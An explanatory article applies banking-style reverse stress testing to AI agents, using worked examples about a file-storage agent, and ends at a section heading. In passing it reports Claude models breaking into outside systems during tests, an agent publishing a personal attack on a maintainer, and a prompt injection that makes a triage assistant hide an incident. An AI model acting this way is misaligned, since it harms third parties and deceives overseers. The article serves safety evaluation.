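# Reverse stress testing of AI systems against expert-specified catastrophic scenarios

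## What reverse stress testing is and where it came from

A stress test measures how an institution or a technical system holds up under severe conditions. In a forward stress test, the ordinary kind, the analyst chooses the conditions and then measures the outcome, such as how much money a bank would lose if unemployment doubled. In a reverse stress test, the analyst starts with a disastrous outcome, such as the bank's collapse, and looks for the conditions that would produce it. Supervisors made the method a routine part of banking after the 2008 financial crisis. When the method is applied to artificial intelligence, the tester starts with a catastrophe that experts have described and tries to find out whether an AI system's behaviour leads to it, and by what path.

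### One bank, tested in both directions

A hypothetical bank has lent heavily to home buyers and fails if it loses £8 billion in a year. Each 1% fall in house prices costs it £0.2 billion, and each percentage point rise in unemployment costs it £1 billion. House prices and unemployment are the bank's risk factors, the outside conditions that its losses depend on. The two cost figures make up its loss model.

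In a forward test, the bank's managers might suppose that house prices fall 15% and unemployment rises 2 points. The loss is 3 + 2 = £5 billion, and the bank survives. A more cautious manager could test a 35% fall in house prices or a 7-point rise in unemployment, each on its own. Either would cost £7 billion, which the bank would also survive. The bank has then passed three tests, two of them harsh, but its managers still do not know what would make it fail.

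The reverse test starts from the £8 billion. If *h* is the percentage fall in house prices and *u* is the rise in unemployment in percentage points, the bank fails whenever 0.2*h* + *u* ≥ 8. A 40% fall in house prices is enough on its own, as is an 8-point rise in unemployment. A 20% fall in prices together with a 4-point rise in unemployment is also enough, even though each of these shocks is milder than one the bank has just survived.

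Since countless combinations satisfy the condition, the analyst needs a way to rank them, and the usual one is plausibility: how likely a set of conditions is under a stated probability model. Such a model takes the form of a distribution, an account of which values a quantity can take and how often each occurs. Suppose that yearly changes in both risk factors follow bell curves centred on no change, with a standard deviation (the usual yardstick of spread) of 10% for house prices and 2 points for unemployment. The 40% crash then lies four standard deviations out, where the height of the curve is proportional to e^(−4²/2) = e^(−8). The mixed case lies two standard deviations out on each factor, and if the two move independently its height is proportional to e^(−(2²+2²)/2) = e^(−4). That makes it about 55 times as likely as the crash in house prices alone. In the general form, as *Simulating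 Stress Laws under Extremal Dependence* (2026) states it, the analyst takes the set *S* of all configurations that produce the chosen disaster and picks the one with the highest probability density *f*:

$$z^* = \arg\max_{z \in S} f(z)$$

The bank fails only in the tail of the distribution, the part that holds its rare, extreme values. The thickness of that tail depends heavily on correlation, the tendency of two quantities to move together, measured on a scale from −1 to 1. Counting every combination of house prices and unemployment that makes it fail, this bank fails in about one year in 430 if the two are independent, and in about one year in 95 if their correlation is 0.5, even though neither has become more volatile. An analyst who describes each factor correctly but misjudges the correlation can therefore be wrong about the probability of failure by a factor of more than four.

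### How supervisors came to require it

The case for reverse stress testing grew out of the failure of conventional stress tests in the financial crisis. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, the international body in which bank supervisors agree common standards, examined that failure in *Principles for sound stress testing practices and supervision* (2009). It found that the "severe" scenarios banks used before the crisis typically produced losses no larger than a quarter's earnings, and often much smaller ones. Many banks replayed past market crises, which held no information about products invented since. Correlations estimated in calm years proved unreliable once the crisis began. When risk managers proposed extreme or unfamiliar scenarios, boards and senior managers often dismissed them as implausible. A reverse stress test makes such scenarios harder to dismiss because it assumes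 from the start that the bank has failed, so the discussion is about what would have caused the failure rather than whether it could happen.

The Counterparty Risk Management Policy Group, an industry body, recommended reverse tests in August 2008. The Basel Committee took up the idea in May 2009, in the ninth of its principles, to uncover hidden risks and the interactions among them. Britain's financial regulator at the time, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then made the tests mandatory in its policy statement PS09/20, *Stress and Scenario Testing*, issued in December 2009. Firms had 12 months to comply, according to Langton's *FSA introduces reverse stress testing requirement* (2009). The FSA's *Reverse stress-testing surgeries* (2011), which answers firms' questions, gives the starting dates as 14 December 2010 for most of the firms concerned and 28 March 2011 for investment firms.

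The British rule, set out in the *Reverse stress testing* chapter of the PRA Rulebook, requires a firm to test its business plan "to failure", assess how likely the circumstances that would cause failure are, and act if the risk exceeds what it is willing to bear. Several details of the regime carry over well to other fields. Failure means the point at which the market loses confidence and the firm can no longer do business, which may come long before its money runs out, so the firm has to think about where that point lies. A scenario qualifies only if the firm fails despite every countermeasure available to its managers. The Financial Services Authority allowed firms to rank their scenarios from more to less likely instead of assigning probabilities.

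Reverse stress testing has since become established. In the European Union, the 2018 *Guidelines on stress testing* from the European Banking Authority (EBA) still apply, and they include reverse tests. The European Central Bank chose a reverse test on geopolitical risk as its thematic exercise for 2026. The Basel Committee's *Stress testing* (2026) defines the method much as the Committee did in 2009, as a process that starts from a pre-defined adverse outcome and identifies scenarios that could lead to it.

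### When nobody can list the dangerous conditions

A forward test covers only the conditions that someone thought to try. Deo (2026), in *Generating Plausible Stress Scenarios via Large Deviations*, points out that handpicked scenarios can miss truly dangerous configurations or dwell on shocks too improbable to matter for any decision. Lengthening the list is a poor remedy, because twenty risk factors with three settings each already make about 3.5 billion combinations. There are usually far fewer disasters than combinations, and people who know a business can often name the few disasters they fear most without knowing how any of them would come about. A reverse test starts from those disasters and searches for the conditions that would cause them.

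The Basel Committee therefore recommended the method especially for new products and markets that had never been through severe strain, and for business lines whose ordinary risk models gave exceptionally favourable results. Its example is a bank with large holdings of complex structured credit, the repackaged loans at the centre of the crisis. Such a bank could have started from widespread losses on those holdings, worked out what kind of market would produce them, and checked whether its hedges would still work in that market, with buyers gone and trading partners in trouble. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, argue that dangerous scenarios that nobody can enumerate are normal for AI agents.

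Working backward still requires imagination, because a search can return only conditions that its model contains. The invented bank above could also fail through a huge internal fraud, which a search over house prices and unemployment would not find. The ranking by likelihood is open to doubt too, since the Basel Committee warned that the statistical relationships behind such probabilities tend to break down under stress, which is when a reverse test relies on them.

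The strength of these objections depends on the form of the test. Hurlin, Lajaunie and Pull (2026), in *Reverse Stress Testing Geopolitical Risk in Corporate Credit Portfolios*, distinguish narrative exercises, where experts construct a scenario in which the bank fails, from model-based ones, where analysts fix a threshold and search for the most probable combination of risk factors that would breach it. Experts can include events that models leave out, such as fraud, but only software can compare billions of combinations. For AI systems it makes sense to use both, with experts describing the catastrophe and software searching for what could lead to it.

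### From banks to AI systems

When reverse stress testing is applied to AI, the bank is replaced by the system under test, which is the AI system whose behaviour is being judged, together with its tools and permissions. Suppose a company lets an AI agent, a model that acts through software over many steps, manage its file storage. An expert scenario replaces the £8 billion loss. This is a catastrophe that people with relevant knowledge have described with its causes, steps and end state, such as the permanent destruction of every copy of the customer records. The risk factors are anything the agent may encounter, such as a vaguely worded instruction, a mislabelled folder, a backup tool that fails without an error message, or malicious text planted in a document. The loss model becomes a simulator, a program that imitates the agent's surroundings and responds to each action roughly as the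 real storage system would, so testers can see whether the agent deletes the records without risking real files.

The method does not fit AI systems exactly. The bank's formula gives the same loss every time for the same inputs, but most agents built on language models choose partly at random, so identical conditions can end well one time and badly the next. A tester therefore needs many runs, where a run is one complete episode of the system acting, real or simulated. The record of a run is called a trajectory, and it lists in order what the agent observed, what it did and what followed. Many runs together give a distribution of outcomes, and the catastrophe, if it is there at all, is normally in the tail.

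Correlation matters here as much as it does for the bank. Suppose a backup fails in one run in 100, and the agent mistakes live files for old ones in one run in 100. If the two failures are independent, they should coincide in about one run in 10,000. But if an overloaded server causes both, they could coincide in as many as one run in 100.

The analogy with banking is probably weakest in how probabilities are estimated. Banks can estimate them from decades of prices and unemployment figures. Testers of a newly released AI agent have little comparable data on confusing instructions or faulty tools, and attackers choose the conditions deliberately. Any claim about the most likely route to disaster therefore rests on assumptions that the testers have to write down and defend.

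### Two questions, and the stages that answer them

Reverse testing of an AI system can address two separate questions. The first is whether the system's behaviour reaches a scenario that experts have already written. A tester can answer this for a stated set of runs by comparing them with the scenario. The second is how a given disaster is most likely to happen. Answering this requires a probability model for the conditions and a way to search through them, such as adaptive stress testing, which engineers developed for aircraft collision-avoidance systems.

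The answers can differ. Ten thousand runs of the storage agent might all leave the customer records intact, while a backward search finds a combination of faults that destroys them but occurred in none of those runs. The runs might also reach the end state by a route the experts never considered. The experts would then have identified a real danger but misjudged its causes, and a safeguard designed around their scenario might not prevent it.

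The whole test runs through six stages, each of which takes something in and passes something on:

1. Writing the scenario. The input is the experts' account of a catastrophe. The output is a version precise enough to check by computer. It consists of features, which are numbers computed from a trajectory (the share of backups deleted, say), and of a scenario region, the set of all feature values that count as the scenario having happened.
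2. Recording behaviour. The tester puts in the system under test and a choice of conditions, and gets out trajectories. Their features form the behaviour range, the distribution of feature values over the recorded runs.
3. Comparing the two. From the scenario region and the behaviour range comes a measure of coverage, the degree to which the range reaches the region.
4. Searching backward. The inputs are the scenario region, a simulator and a probability model for the conditions. The outputs are the likeliest conditions that lead into the region and the steps along the way.
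5. Estimating rare events. From the same probability model and the paths already found, the tester estimates how often the catastrophe would occur, with a margin of error.
6. Checking the simulator. The tester compares simulated behaviour with real records and decides which of the earlier results to keep. This stage carries most weight when the simulator is itself a learned model, whose rules come from fitting data and not from an engineer's specification.

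Answering the coverage question requires only the first three stages, plus the simulator check if the runs were simulated. A path found in the backward search can also go back into stage 2 as a new set of conditions to record.

This six-stage procedure combines methods from several fields. The reversed question comes from bank supervision, the search through a simulator from safety engineering, the estimation of rare events from statistics, and the recording of agents' runs from AI evaluation. The combination does not yet have a track record, although each method has one in its original field. It is also not an established standard for AI, and testers have no AI equivalent of the bank supervisors' rules to follow.

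### How it differs from red teaming and benchmarks

The established practice closest to reverse stress testing is red teaming, in which people or programs try to provoke failures. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a version that starts from the argument for why a system is safe. The red team picks a property the argument depends on and looks for any situation in which that property fails. A single counterexample exposes a weakness, but finding none proves much less, because an untried attack might have succeeded.

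Programs now do some of this work. *ProbeAgent* (2026) describes a search that builds executable tests, each with an automatic checker and a reference solution. It tries to find as many distinct, well-supported kinds of failure as a fixed budget allows, whether or not the conditions that cause them are likely to arise in use. In a reverse stress test, by contrast, the tester names the disaster beforehand, and the result includes how plausible the route to it is. Reverse stress testing still shares red teaming's main weakness, because a search that finds nothing may have covered the wrong places.

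Benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, are forward tests. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026), for example, presents 100 invented tasks in which something has already gone wrong, such as a missing attachment or a denied permission, and measures whether the agent reports the problem honestly. The tasks cover five types of failure, with 20 tasks for each, spread evenly over five kinds of prompt, one of which presses the agent to conceal what happened. The researchers fixed the tasks before running any model, which allows a fair comparison between models. But a perfect score would apply only to those 100 situations, while a reverse test is meant to find situations that nobody thought to include.

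## Turning an expert's catastrophe into something that can be tested

Experts usually describe a catastrophe as a story, but a tester with ten thousand runs to sort needs a rule that a computer can apply to each one. To turn the story into a rule, the tester names the end state, traces its causes, chooses features, sets thresholds for those features, and widens the single story into a scenario region. Each step loses some of the story, and the results will be easier to interpret if testers record what they dropped.

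### The end state and its causes

An end state has to be observable, so "the agent turns against the company" has to be replaced with something a program can check, such as whether any recoverable copy of the customer records still exists. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) suggests starting from an operational objective, an outcome that the system is there to preserve, and treating its violation as the failure. In its example, an AI assistant sorts security alerts. An attacker plants instructions in material that the assistant later retrieves, and the assistant downgrades a serious incident, so no human analyst sees it. A tester who looked only for stolen passwords or server break-ins would miss this failure because it involves neither.

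Allahbakhsh and colleagues count a mistake as a failure of this kind only if the attacker has a feasible route, the assumptions about what the attacker can do are stated, and the behaviour can be observed. A reverse stress test does not need an attacker, since a mislabelled folder may cause as much damage as a malicious document, but the other requirements still apply.

For the storage agent, the objective is that the company can always recover its customer records. This is narrower than what the expert feared, which may have been that patients would go without prescriptions or that the company would go bankrupt. The tester has replaced that catastrophe with the last event leading up to it that the storage system can detect.

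The next step is to lay out the causes, for which safety engineers have two standard diagrams. A fault tree starts from the unwanted outcome and works backward to the combinations of causes that could produce it, while an event tree starts from one initiating event and follows its possible consequences forward (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*). A fault tree for the storage agent would have the loss of all recoverable copies at the top. The level below would list the conditions that must all hold: the agent deletes the live records, it deletes the backups, and nobody steps in while recovery is still possible. Each condition has alternative causes. For example, the agent might delete the live records because of a vague instruction, a mislabelled folder or planted text. An event tree could start with the mislabelled folder and branch on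 whether the agent opens the files before deleting them.

Such diagrams handle loops badly. If a folder or its backup is emptied by mistake, an agent might notice that the two no longer match and try to fix the difference by copying the empty folder over the full one. The agent's response to the first deletion causes the second, but a tree that lists the two deletions as separate causes doesn't show the connection.

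### Two numbers for the storage agent

The tester now needs features that a program can compute from any trajectory. For the storage agent, *x*₁ is the scale of deletion, based on how many copies of customer records the agent deletes, including backups, and *x*₂ is the delay before a person learns of the deletion. Copies and hours are different units, so the tester standardises each feature by subtracting its average over a set of ordinary runs and dividing by its standard deviation. A value of 0 is then average, and a value of 3 is three standard deviations above the average.

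Both quantities vary so widely that a logarithmic scale suits them. Suppose a typical run deletes 100 copies, and each unit increase in *x*₁ multiplies that number by ten. Suppose also that a person typically learns of a deletion after one hour, and each unit increase in *x*₂ multiplies that delay by four.

Expert A's scenario, the point (3, 3), is an agent that mistakes live records for old ones at five o'clock on a Friday and deletes 100,000 copies. The storage provider keeps deleted files in a recycle bin for 48 hours, but nobody notices the deletion until nine on Monday morning, 64 hours later, when the bin has already emptied. Expert B's scenario, the point (5, 1), is an agent that runs short of space, deletes ten million copies and empties the bin straight away. Staff notice after four hours, which is already too late.

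The two features leave out most of each story. At the point (4, 2), a million copies have disappeared and 16 hours have passed. This is a nuisance if the files are still in the bin and a disaster if the agent has emptied it, but *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the same in both cases. A third feature for the state of the bin would separate them, but each extra feature makes the region harder to describe and takes more runs to explore. The features also leave out the agent's reasons, so a run in which it misread a label can have the same values as one in which it followed an attacker's instructions.

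### From two points to a region

A threshold turns a degree of harm into a yes or a no. Suppose the experts agree that harm grows with both features, and that each of their stories is only just bad enough to count as a catastrophe. The straight line through (3, 3) and (5, 1) is *x*₁ + *x*₂ = 6, and the scenario region consists of that line and everything beyond it:

$$x_1 + x_2 \ge 6$$

On these scales, a deletion ten times as large makes up for a delay a quarter as long. A run scoring 5.9 counts as safe and one scoring 6.1 as a catastrophe, although the company would hardly notice the difference, so it makes sense to record the score as well as the label.

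The region also includes cases that neither expert described. Few would dispute including a run worse than expert A's in both respects, but (4, 2) is included only because the tester drew a straight line. Further out, at (0, 6), the agent deletes an ordinary 100 copies and nobody learns of it for 4,096 hours, or nearly six months. The rule counts this as a catastrophe, but the experts might well disagree. Before recording any runs, testers can ask the experts about a few such points and bend or cut off the boundary where they object. The storage example keeps the straight line to keep the arithmetic simple.

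A region that contains both (3, 3) and (5, 1) preserves the two experts' disagreement, including the different causes they have in mind. Averaging their stories would have been a mistake, because the midpoint, (4, 2), is a scenario neither expert described and may not even be a disaster.

### How much detail to keep

If the tester had kept expert A's story exactly as told, no run would ever match it, because the chance of continuously varying features landing on exactly (3, 3) is zero. Allowing some tolerance around the numbers helps little if the story's other details must also match. Suppose there are six, such as the day of the week and the name of the folder, and each appears independently in a quarter of catastrophic runs. Only one catastrophic run in 4⁶, or 4,096, would then match all six. The tester could see the agent destroy the records thousands of times and still report that the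 scenario had not occurred.

A loose rule, by contrast, matches harmless runs. If the tester dropped the delay and counted every run with *x*₁ ≥ 3, the rule would match a run in which a manager orders the agent to delete 100,000 expired copies and watches it do so. The full rule excludes that run because a person knows of the deletion within a minute, which puts *x*₂ at about −3 and the sum near 0. But even the full rule matches some harmless runs. A routine clean-up of 100,000 expired copies on a Friday evening, which staff first look at on Monday, lands close to expert A's point. Testers therefore have to read the trajectories behind a match before they call it a catastrophe.

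One way to choose which details to keep is to ask the expert, for each detail, whether the outcome would still be a catastrophe without it. If the deletion would be just as bad on a Tuesday, the scenario doesn't need to specify Friday. The 64-hour delay has to stay in some form, because expert A's disaster depends on the bin emptying before anyone looks. Details that the tester removes from the scenario region can still be used later as test conditions.

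### Asking several experts

A single expert may have one memorable accident in mind, so risk analysts prefer to question several people in a structured way. The best-known procedure is the Delphi method. A coordinator collects written answers in private, shows everyone the anonymous spread of answers with the reasons behind them, and asks again, usually for two or three rounds. The answers are private so that the most senior person doesn't decide the result for everyone. Murray and colleagues use a modified version called the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Participants give private estimates before and after discussing their differences, and they do not have to agree. In the storage example, expert A might learn from the discussion that an agent can empty the recycle bin, and raise an estimate that was based on the 48 hours of protection.

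The coordinator can use calibration questions to judge how far to trust each expert's numbers. The questions cover quantities with known answers, such as how long past storage failures went unnoticed, and the expert gives a range that they are 90% sure contains the truth. Over 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert's ranges should contain about 18 of the answers. An expert whose ranges contain only 9 is overconfident, and the coordinator can widen that person's later ranges or give them less weight. This is harder to do for AI because there is no set of past AI catastrophes to ask about, and experts who judge ordinary outages well may not judge catastrophes well.

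The coordinator then has to pool the answers, and the choice of formula matters a great deal for rare events. Suppose one expert puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 100 and another puts it at 1 in 10,000. The ordinary average is about 1 in 200, which mostly reflects the more worried expert. The geometric mean, which is the square root of their product, is 1 in 1,000. Neither formula is correct in general, and when experts differ this much, the range is more informative than either average.

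People often judge a scenario more likely when it has more detail, a serious error because adding detail can only lower its probability or leave it unchanged. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment in which they asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off relations. The second group gave the higher probability, even though a break in relations is at least as likely as a break and an invasion together. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, which made the whole story easier to believe.

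Expert scenarios for AI are exposed to the same error, because a good scenario explains how each step leads to the next. Estimating each step separately partly corrects this. If a story has five steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole story has a probability of 0.8⁵, or about 33%, which is lower than most people would guess. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, an essay on risk models for AI, cites older studies in which splitting an estimate into parts gave better results than estimating the total directly, but adds that this may not hold for AI risk models. Other routes may also lead to the same disaster, so the probability of the story is only a lower limit on the probability of the disaster.

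Surveys of many experts run into a related difficulty when their categories overlap. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Delphi study by Noetel (2026), 272 experts rated 24 AI risks over three rounds, and the results put each risk at more than 5% likely to cause catastrophic outcomes. If each probability were exactly 5% and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.95²⁴, or about 71%. If the risks all stemmed from the same few underlying events, it could be close to 5%. The individual ratings are consistent with either case, so they are more useful for choosing which catastrophes to write up as scenarios than for estimating how likely any scenario is.

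### Recent risk models and the European code

The most developed attempt to turn expert scenarios about AI into numbers is the method of Murray and colleagues, researchers at the non-profit SaferAI. They first sort possible harms by who acts, what the target is and how the harm occurs, then choose representative combinations because nobody can model them all. Each cyberattack model has four parts: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that every necessary step succeeds, and the damage from a successful attack.

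In an invented example, 20 groups each make five attempts a year, or 100 in total. An attack needs three steps with success rates of 50%, 20% and 10%, so 1% of attempts succeed. If each successful attack causes $50 million in damage, the expected damage without AI is $50 million a year. If an AI model raises the success rate of the second step from 20% to 40%, the expected damage doubles. Experts estimate such changes from evidence like the model's benchmark scores. They give each quantity as a most likely value with a range around it, and a computer draws thousands of random values from those ranges to produce a distribution of yearly damage.

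A distribution of this kind can be compared with a limit, as is already done in aviation. Murray and colleagues cite the American rule that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. They acknowledge that data on harm from AI are still too scarce to validate most such models, and they do not claim that the method suits diffuse harms such as labour market disruption. A reverse stress test could use the scenarios and the elicited probabilities, but it would need to replace other parts of the method. Neither expert's story about the storage agent involves an attacker, so the test would count the agents in use instead of attackers, and rely on recorded behaviour instead of benchmark scores.

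Assembling human experts is slow, and few people know both AI and the field in which the harm would occur. SaferAI's companion report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025), applies the method to nine risk models and tries out experts simulated by language models alongside a human Delphi study. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) tests such simulated panels on three cybersecurity benchmarks, checking whether their estimates respond sensibly to new evidence, predict quantities that researchers can verify, and agree with human experts. These are reasonable checks, but benchmark results are far easier to verify than the probability of a catastrophe. Experts simulated by the same language model also share its training data, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among people who gained their expertise separately.

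Written scenarios have meanwhile become part of European regulation. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way for providers of such models to comply with the EU's AI Act, according to a statement by the independent experts who led the drafting of its safety and security chapter (*AI Act Documents*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). That chapter applies only to providers of the most advanced models. Companies that sign it must identify systemic risks, which include cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. For each risk, Measure 2.2 commits them to developing "appropriate systemic risk scenarios", with an appropriate number of scenarios and level of detail.

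The measure consists only of that sentence. It lets each company decide how many scenarios to write and how detailed to make them, and these choices determine whether any run could match one. It also doesn't require companies to define an end state in measurable terms or search backward from it. The Code does require signatories to then evaluate the model and to model and estimate each risk, so the scenarios are meant to inform further analysis. Its safety chapter covers models rather than complete AI systems, though its preamble recognises that an assessment should include the surrounding software as far as a company can reasonably foresee it. Most of the risk in a case like the storage agent's lies in that software, because it determines whether the model has permission to delete files.

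### What happened when 110 banks wrote their own scenarios

The largest recent trial of scenario writing for a reverse stress test took place in banking. In December 2025 the European Central Bank (ECB, 2025) asked 110 banks it directly supervises to identify the most relevant geopolitical events that could reduce their core capital ratio by at least 300 basis points. This ratio is a bank's highest-quality capital divided by its risk-weighted assets. A fall of 300 basis points, or three percentage points, would take a bank from 16% to 13%. The specified outcome was therefore a heavy loss, whereas British rules require firms to consider failure.

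The ECB's *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* reported the results in July 2026. Supervisors had chosen 300 basis points as the minimum loss because it was somewhat worse than the median loss of 225 to 250 basis points in European banking sectors that had lost capital in a given year over the previous 15 to 20 years. About 20% of the banks chose a higher figure. Banks could not assume any new government rescue and had to trace the damage through financial markets, the real economy, and threats to safety and security.

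The end state was fixed, but the banks' stories varied widely. Banks wrote about wars, sanctions, broken supply chains, political instability and cyberattacks. About a quarter named a Middle East conflict that included the closure of the Strait of Hormuz. Some stories were also more coherent than others. In some cases the ECB found no clear connection between a bank's simulation and the loans most exposed to the events in it, and a few banks projected that loan losses would fall when they should have risen. The planned countermeasures looked sensible individually, but 59% of banks intended to suspend or cut dividends and 40% intended to sell portfolios. Portfolio sales raise less money when many banks attempt them at once.

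The severity of the assumed shocks varied as much as the stories did. The ECB compared each shock with the historical record for the same variable, such as economic output or house prices, and found that some banks needed much larger shocks than others to reach the same loss. If a bank needs a statistically implausible shock, it may be safe, or its model may underestimate the losses that shocks cause. The bank in the opening example loses £1 billion for each point of unemployment and fails after a rise of 8 points. If its model wrongly put the loss at £0.5 billion per point, the reverse test would return a rise of 16 points, the same result as for a bank that really was half as sensitive.

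Weak models appeared to explain at least some of the results. Several banks projected almost no strain on their liquidity (the cash and easily sold assets they hold for emergencies) in scenarios that destroyed much of their capital, although liquidity and capital problems have tended to occur together in past crises. The same doubt applies to the storage agent. If it destroys the records in simulation only under an absurd combination of faults, the agent may be robust, or the simulator may fail to model how one fault affects the next.

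War broke out in Iran in late February 2026, and the Strait of Hormuz closed. According to a news report in Space War, the strait normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil and gas, and the closure applied to the ships of certain countries. A bank that had written "the Strait closes" into its scenario would have needed a rule for whether a partial closure counted.

*Crisis?* (Pielichata, 2026), whose full headline includes the claim that the stress test "failed to see Strait", reported that some banks had focused mainly on tariffs. The article, which Central Banking reprinted, also reported that ECB officials felt vindicated by the crisis because they had ordered a test of geopolitical risk just under three months earlier. The ECB's results don't show when banks completed their scenarios, so some of the quarter of banks that named the Strait may have added it after it closed.

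The ECB has stressed that it asked each bank for the scenario most relevant and material to it, not the most likely one. Its December announcement supports this, as it already used the words "most relevant". A bank with large loans to exporters could reasonably have chosen tariffs even if it thought a war in the Gulf more likely. A collection of scenarios chosen this way therefore doesn't show how likely any of them is. A later comment article, *The ECB's geopolitical stress test needs a price*, objects that only a market could establish what insurance against such losses should cost, and that no such market exists. Testers who collect AI scenarios also have to choose between relevance and likelihood, and tell their experts which one they want before anyone starts writing.

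## Recording the range of a system's behaviour

After defining a scenario region, the tester needs runs of the system to compare with it. Some come from observing the system at work and others from a simulator. Both give only a sample of what the system might do, and the conclusions depend on how the tester obtained that sample.

### Where runs come from

The main sources of observed and simulated runs differ in what they leave out and in who chooses the inputs, which are the conditions the system encounters during a run.

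| Source | What the tester samples | Who chooses the inputs | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs | Everyday use | Users and circumstances | Rare conditions, and anything the log omits |
| Supervised trials | Real tasks in a limited setting | The tester | Conditions too risky to permit, and harm that supervisors prevent |
| Incidents | Runs that went wrong | Nobody | Runs that ended well, and harm that nobody noticed |
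| Driving simulators | Journeys on modelled roads | Engineers, often using recorded traffic | Events that nobody programmed |
| Mock software | Tasks with imitation tools and files | Test designers | Quirks of the live system and its users |
| Tools or users played by a language model | Conversations and tool results that the model makes up | The tester, in outline, and the model, in detail | Details that the model gets wrong or rarely invents |

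A year of logs from the storage agent would show what the company's staff actually ask for. But if the backup tool worked all year, the logs would not show what the agent does when that tool fails. Logs can also lack facts the tester needs. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent safety by Qi, Li and colleagues, lists tamper-evident logs among the safeguards an agent needs, with personal information removed where necessary. If that removal also deleted the names of the customer files, the tester could no longer count the lost copies.

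Very large collections of runs are hard to search completely and can produce misleading failure rates. In 2026 the AI developer Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but the search missed a set of runs with internet access, which contained the fourth. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts from its tests and training. A first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and a Claude model reviewed those and found no other incident as severe. Dividing four by 481 million would give a misleadingly low failure rate, because the first pass found no signs of internet access in 98% of the transcripts. A useful rate would count only runs in which the model could have reached an outside system.

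Incident reports have the opposite problem, because they don't include the number of runs that went well. Anthropic (2026) describes an incident from ordinary use in which an agent published a personal attack on a volunteer maintainer of the matplotlib software library who had rejected its code. The incident shows that such behaviour is possible and gives testers a situation to recreate, but it can't be used to estimate how often the behaviour occurs.

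Simulators let testers create conditions that are missing from the logs. A driving simulator can send a child out from behind a parked van at a thousand different speeds without endangering anyone. Mock software can break the storage agent's backup tool on demand and restore every file afterwards. A language model that simulates the tools' responses is more flexible, because nobody has to program each response, but it may report that a folder is empty and later list the files in it. A learned simulator can also be least accurate in the extreme conditions that a reverse stress test is meant to examine.

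### From runs to a behaviour range

To build the behaviour range, the tester draws a set of inputs at random, runs the system, computes the features from the trajectory, and repeats. For the storage agent, one draw might be an instruction from last year's logs, a folder layout, a starting time, and whether the backup tool works. Each run yields values for the scale of deletion, *x*₁, and the delay before anyone learns of it, *x*₂.

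Suppose that both features follow bell curves with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that their correlation is 0.8 because the biggest clean-ups tend to run at night, when nobody is watching. The scenario region is *x*₁ + *x*₂ ≥ 6. The variance of the sum is 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.8 = 3.6, so its standard deviation is √3.6, or about 1.90. The region begins 3.16 standard deviations above the average, and a run lands in it with probability 0.00078, or about once in 1,300 runs. A tester who recorded the two features separately and assumed they were independent would estimate about one in 90,000, so testers have to record the two values as a pair for each run.

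The measured rate of catastrophe depends on the input distribution, the stated mix of conditions from which the tester drew. Suppose a faulty backup tool raises the chance of catastrophe from 1 in 5,000 to 3 in 100. If 2% of runs include the fault, the overall rate is 0.98 × 0.0002 + 0.02 × 0.03, or about 0.0008. A tester who wants more eventful runs might put the fault in half of them, and would then find a rate of about 0.015, 19 times higher for the same agent. Both rates are correct for their own mix, and a tester who has recorded the rates with and without the fault can convert one into the other. This conversion isn't possible from a report that gives only the overall rate, such as "1.5% of runs failed".

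### When no run fails

Suppose the tester records *n* runs and none of them fails. If each run fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of that happening is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. A thousand runs without a catastrophe put the upper bound on the rate at 0.3%. If the company uses the agent 10,000 times a year, a rate of 0.3% would mean 30 catastrophes a year.

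The storage agent's true rate, 0.078%, is well below that bound, and the chance that a thousand runs all miss the region is (1 − 0.00078)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 46%. The tester needs about 3,800 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one catastrophe. Showing that a failure happens less than once in a million runs would take three million runs without a failure, so testers need other methods for rarer events.

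The rule also assumes that the tester recognises every failure. If the program that checks the trajectories detects only half of the catastrophes, the bound doubles to 6/*n*. The rule is also less reliable when the runs are not independent, because a thousand runs that share one folder layout provide much less information than a thousand with different layouts.

A second calculation addresses behaviour that nobody has defined in advance. The tester sorts the runs into kinds of behaviour and counts the kinds that appeared exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, divides that count by the number of runs:

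$$P(\text{next run shows a new kind}) \approx \frac{\text{kinds seen exactly once}}{\text{number of runs}}$$

Dividing the number of behaviours that appeared exactly once by the number of runs estimates the chance that the next run shows something new. This works because a run's behaviour would be new to someone who had seen only the other runs exactly when that behaviour appeared once. If 1,000 runs of the storage agent show 40 kinds of behaviour and 12 of them appeared once, the chance that the next run shows something new is about 1.2%.

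The estimate depends on how finely the tester sorts behaviour into kinds. If "deletes old files" is one kind, few runs will look unique, but if every exact sequence of commands is its own kind, nearly all of them will. The estimate also doesn't show whether the unseen behaviour is dangerous. Testers can use it to decide when to stop, since a tester who still finds a new kind of behaviour in one run in twenty has not yet seen the system's full range.

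### Automated audits of language models

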